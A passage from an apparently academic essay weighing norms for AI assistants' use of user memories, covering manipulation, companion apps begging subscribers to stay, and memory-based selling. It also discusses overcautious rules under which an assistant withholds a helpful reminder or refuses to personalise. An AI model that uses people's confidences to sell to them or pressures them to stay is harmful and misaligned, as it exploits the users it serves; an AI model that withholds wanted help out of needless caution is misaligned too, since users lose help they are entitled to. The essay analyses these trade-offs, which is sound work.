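A norm of holding users to their earlier goals fails when they change their minds. Massimo Renzo argues that even well-meant manipulation fails to treat people as free to choose whether to pursue their own goals. An assistant that holds someone in June to a resolution they made in January may be doing the same. It can't easily tell a lapse from a change of mind, and a company that sells a health app by subscription has a financial reason to treat every change of mind as a lapse, because it loses subscribers when they give up.

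New rules could still be justified even though the measured effects of memory are small, because the trials didn't focus on people who were grieving or in debt. On the fiduciary view, using someone's confidences to sell to them is wrong even if it doesn't work. Companies would also lose very little by not using recognition to sell if it barely increases sales.

The same point also counts against the restriction, since users would gain little from it. Developers might protect people better by addressing tactics that seemed to matter more in the book experiment, such as discouraging customers from buying unsponsored products. Small effects are a good reason to start with norms that are easy to adopt, such as truthfulness, and to wait for better evidence before requiring harder ones, such as separate memory systems for advice and selling.

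Some users may prefer to be charmed, and may happily pay for a flattering companion. Sarah Buss argues that autonomous people would not necessarily reject manipulation, because it is often harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. But people can want charm without wanting it used to sell them things. A user could choose an affectionate character and still expect the app to state its prices plainly.

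But companion apps sell affection. A subscriber who knows the character is software may still want it to beg them to stay, and a norm against exclusive bonds would override that choice. Defenders of the norm could argue that people can't foresee how attached they will become. This is probably true of some users, but patronising to others.

Strict rules could also make assistants colder and less useful. *PersistBench* (2026) includes a set of instructions that tells a model to ignore all memories by default and "Never use memories to build rapport". If Owen asked for holiday ideas, an assistant following these instructions might not mention his savings goal, although he would probably want the reminder. The proposed norms would allow it because they limit what memories are used for, not how often. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* takes a similar approach. It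 also measures beneficial uses of memory, which a system can't achieve by refusing to personalise anything.

A model will sometimes misjudge what a memory is for. If developers train it hard to avoid pressure, it may not mention the flat when Owen is about to book a $900 holiday, which is when he most needs the reminder. Strict rules could also reduce the money available for free assistants. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence*, a moderate limit on advertising can improve some of the cheaper versions of a chatbot, but a tighter limit weakens the company's incentive to pay for quality. If selling based on recognition earned a lot of money, a ban would hurt some people who can't afford a subscription.
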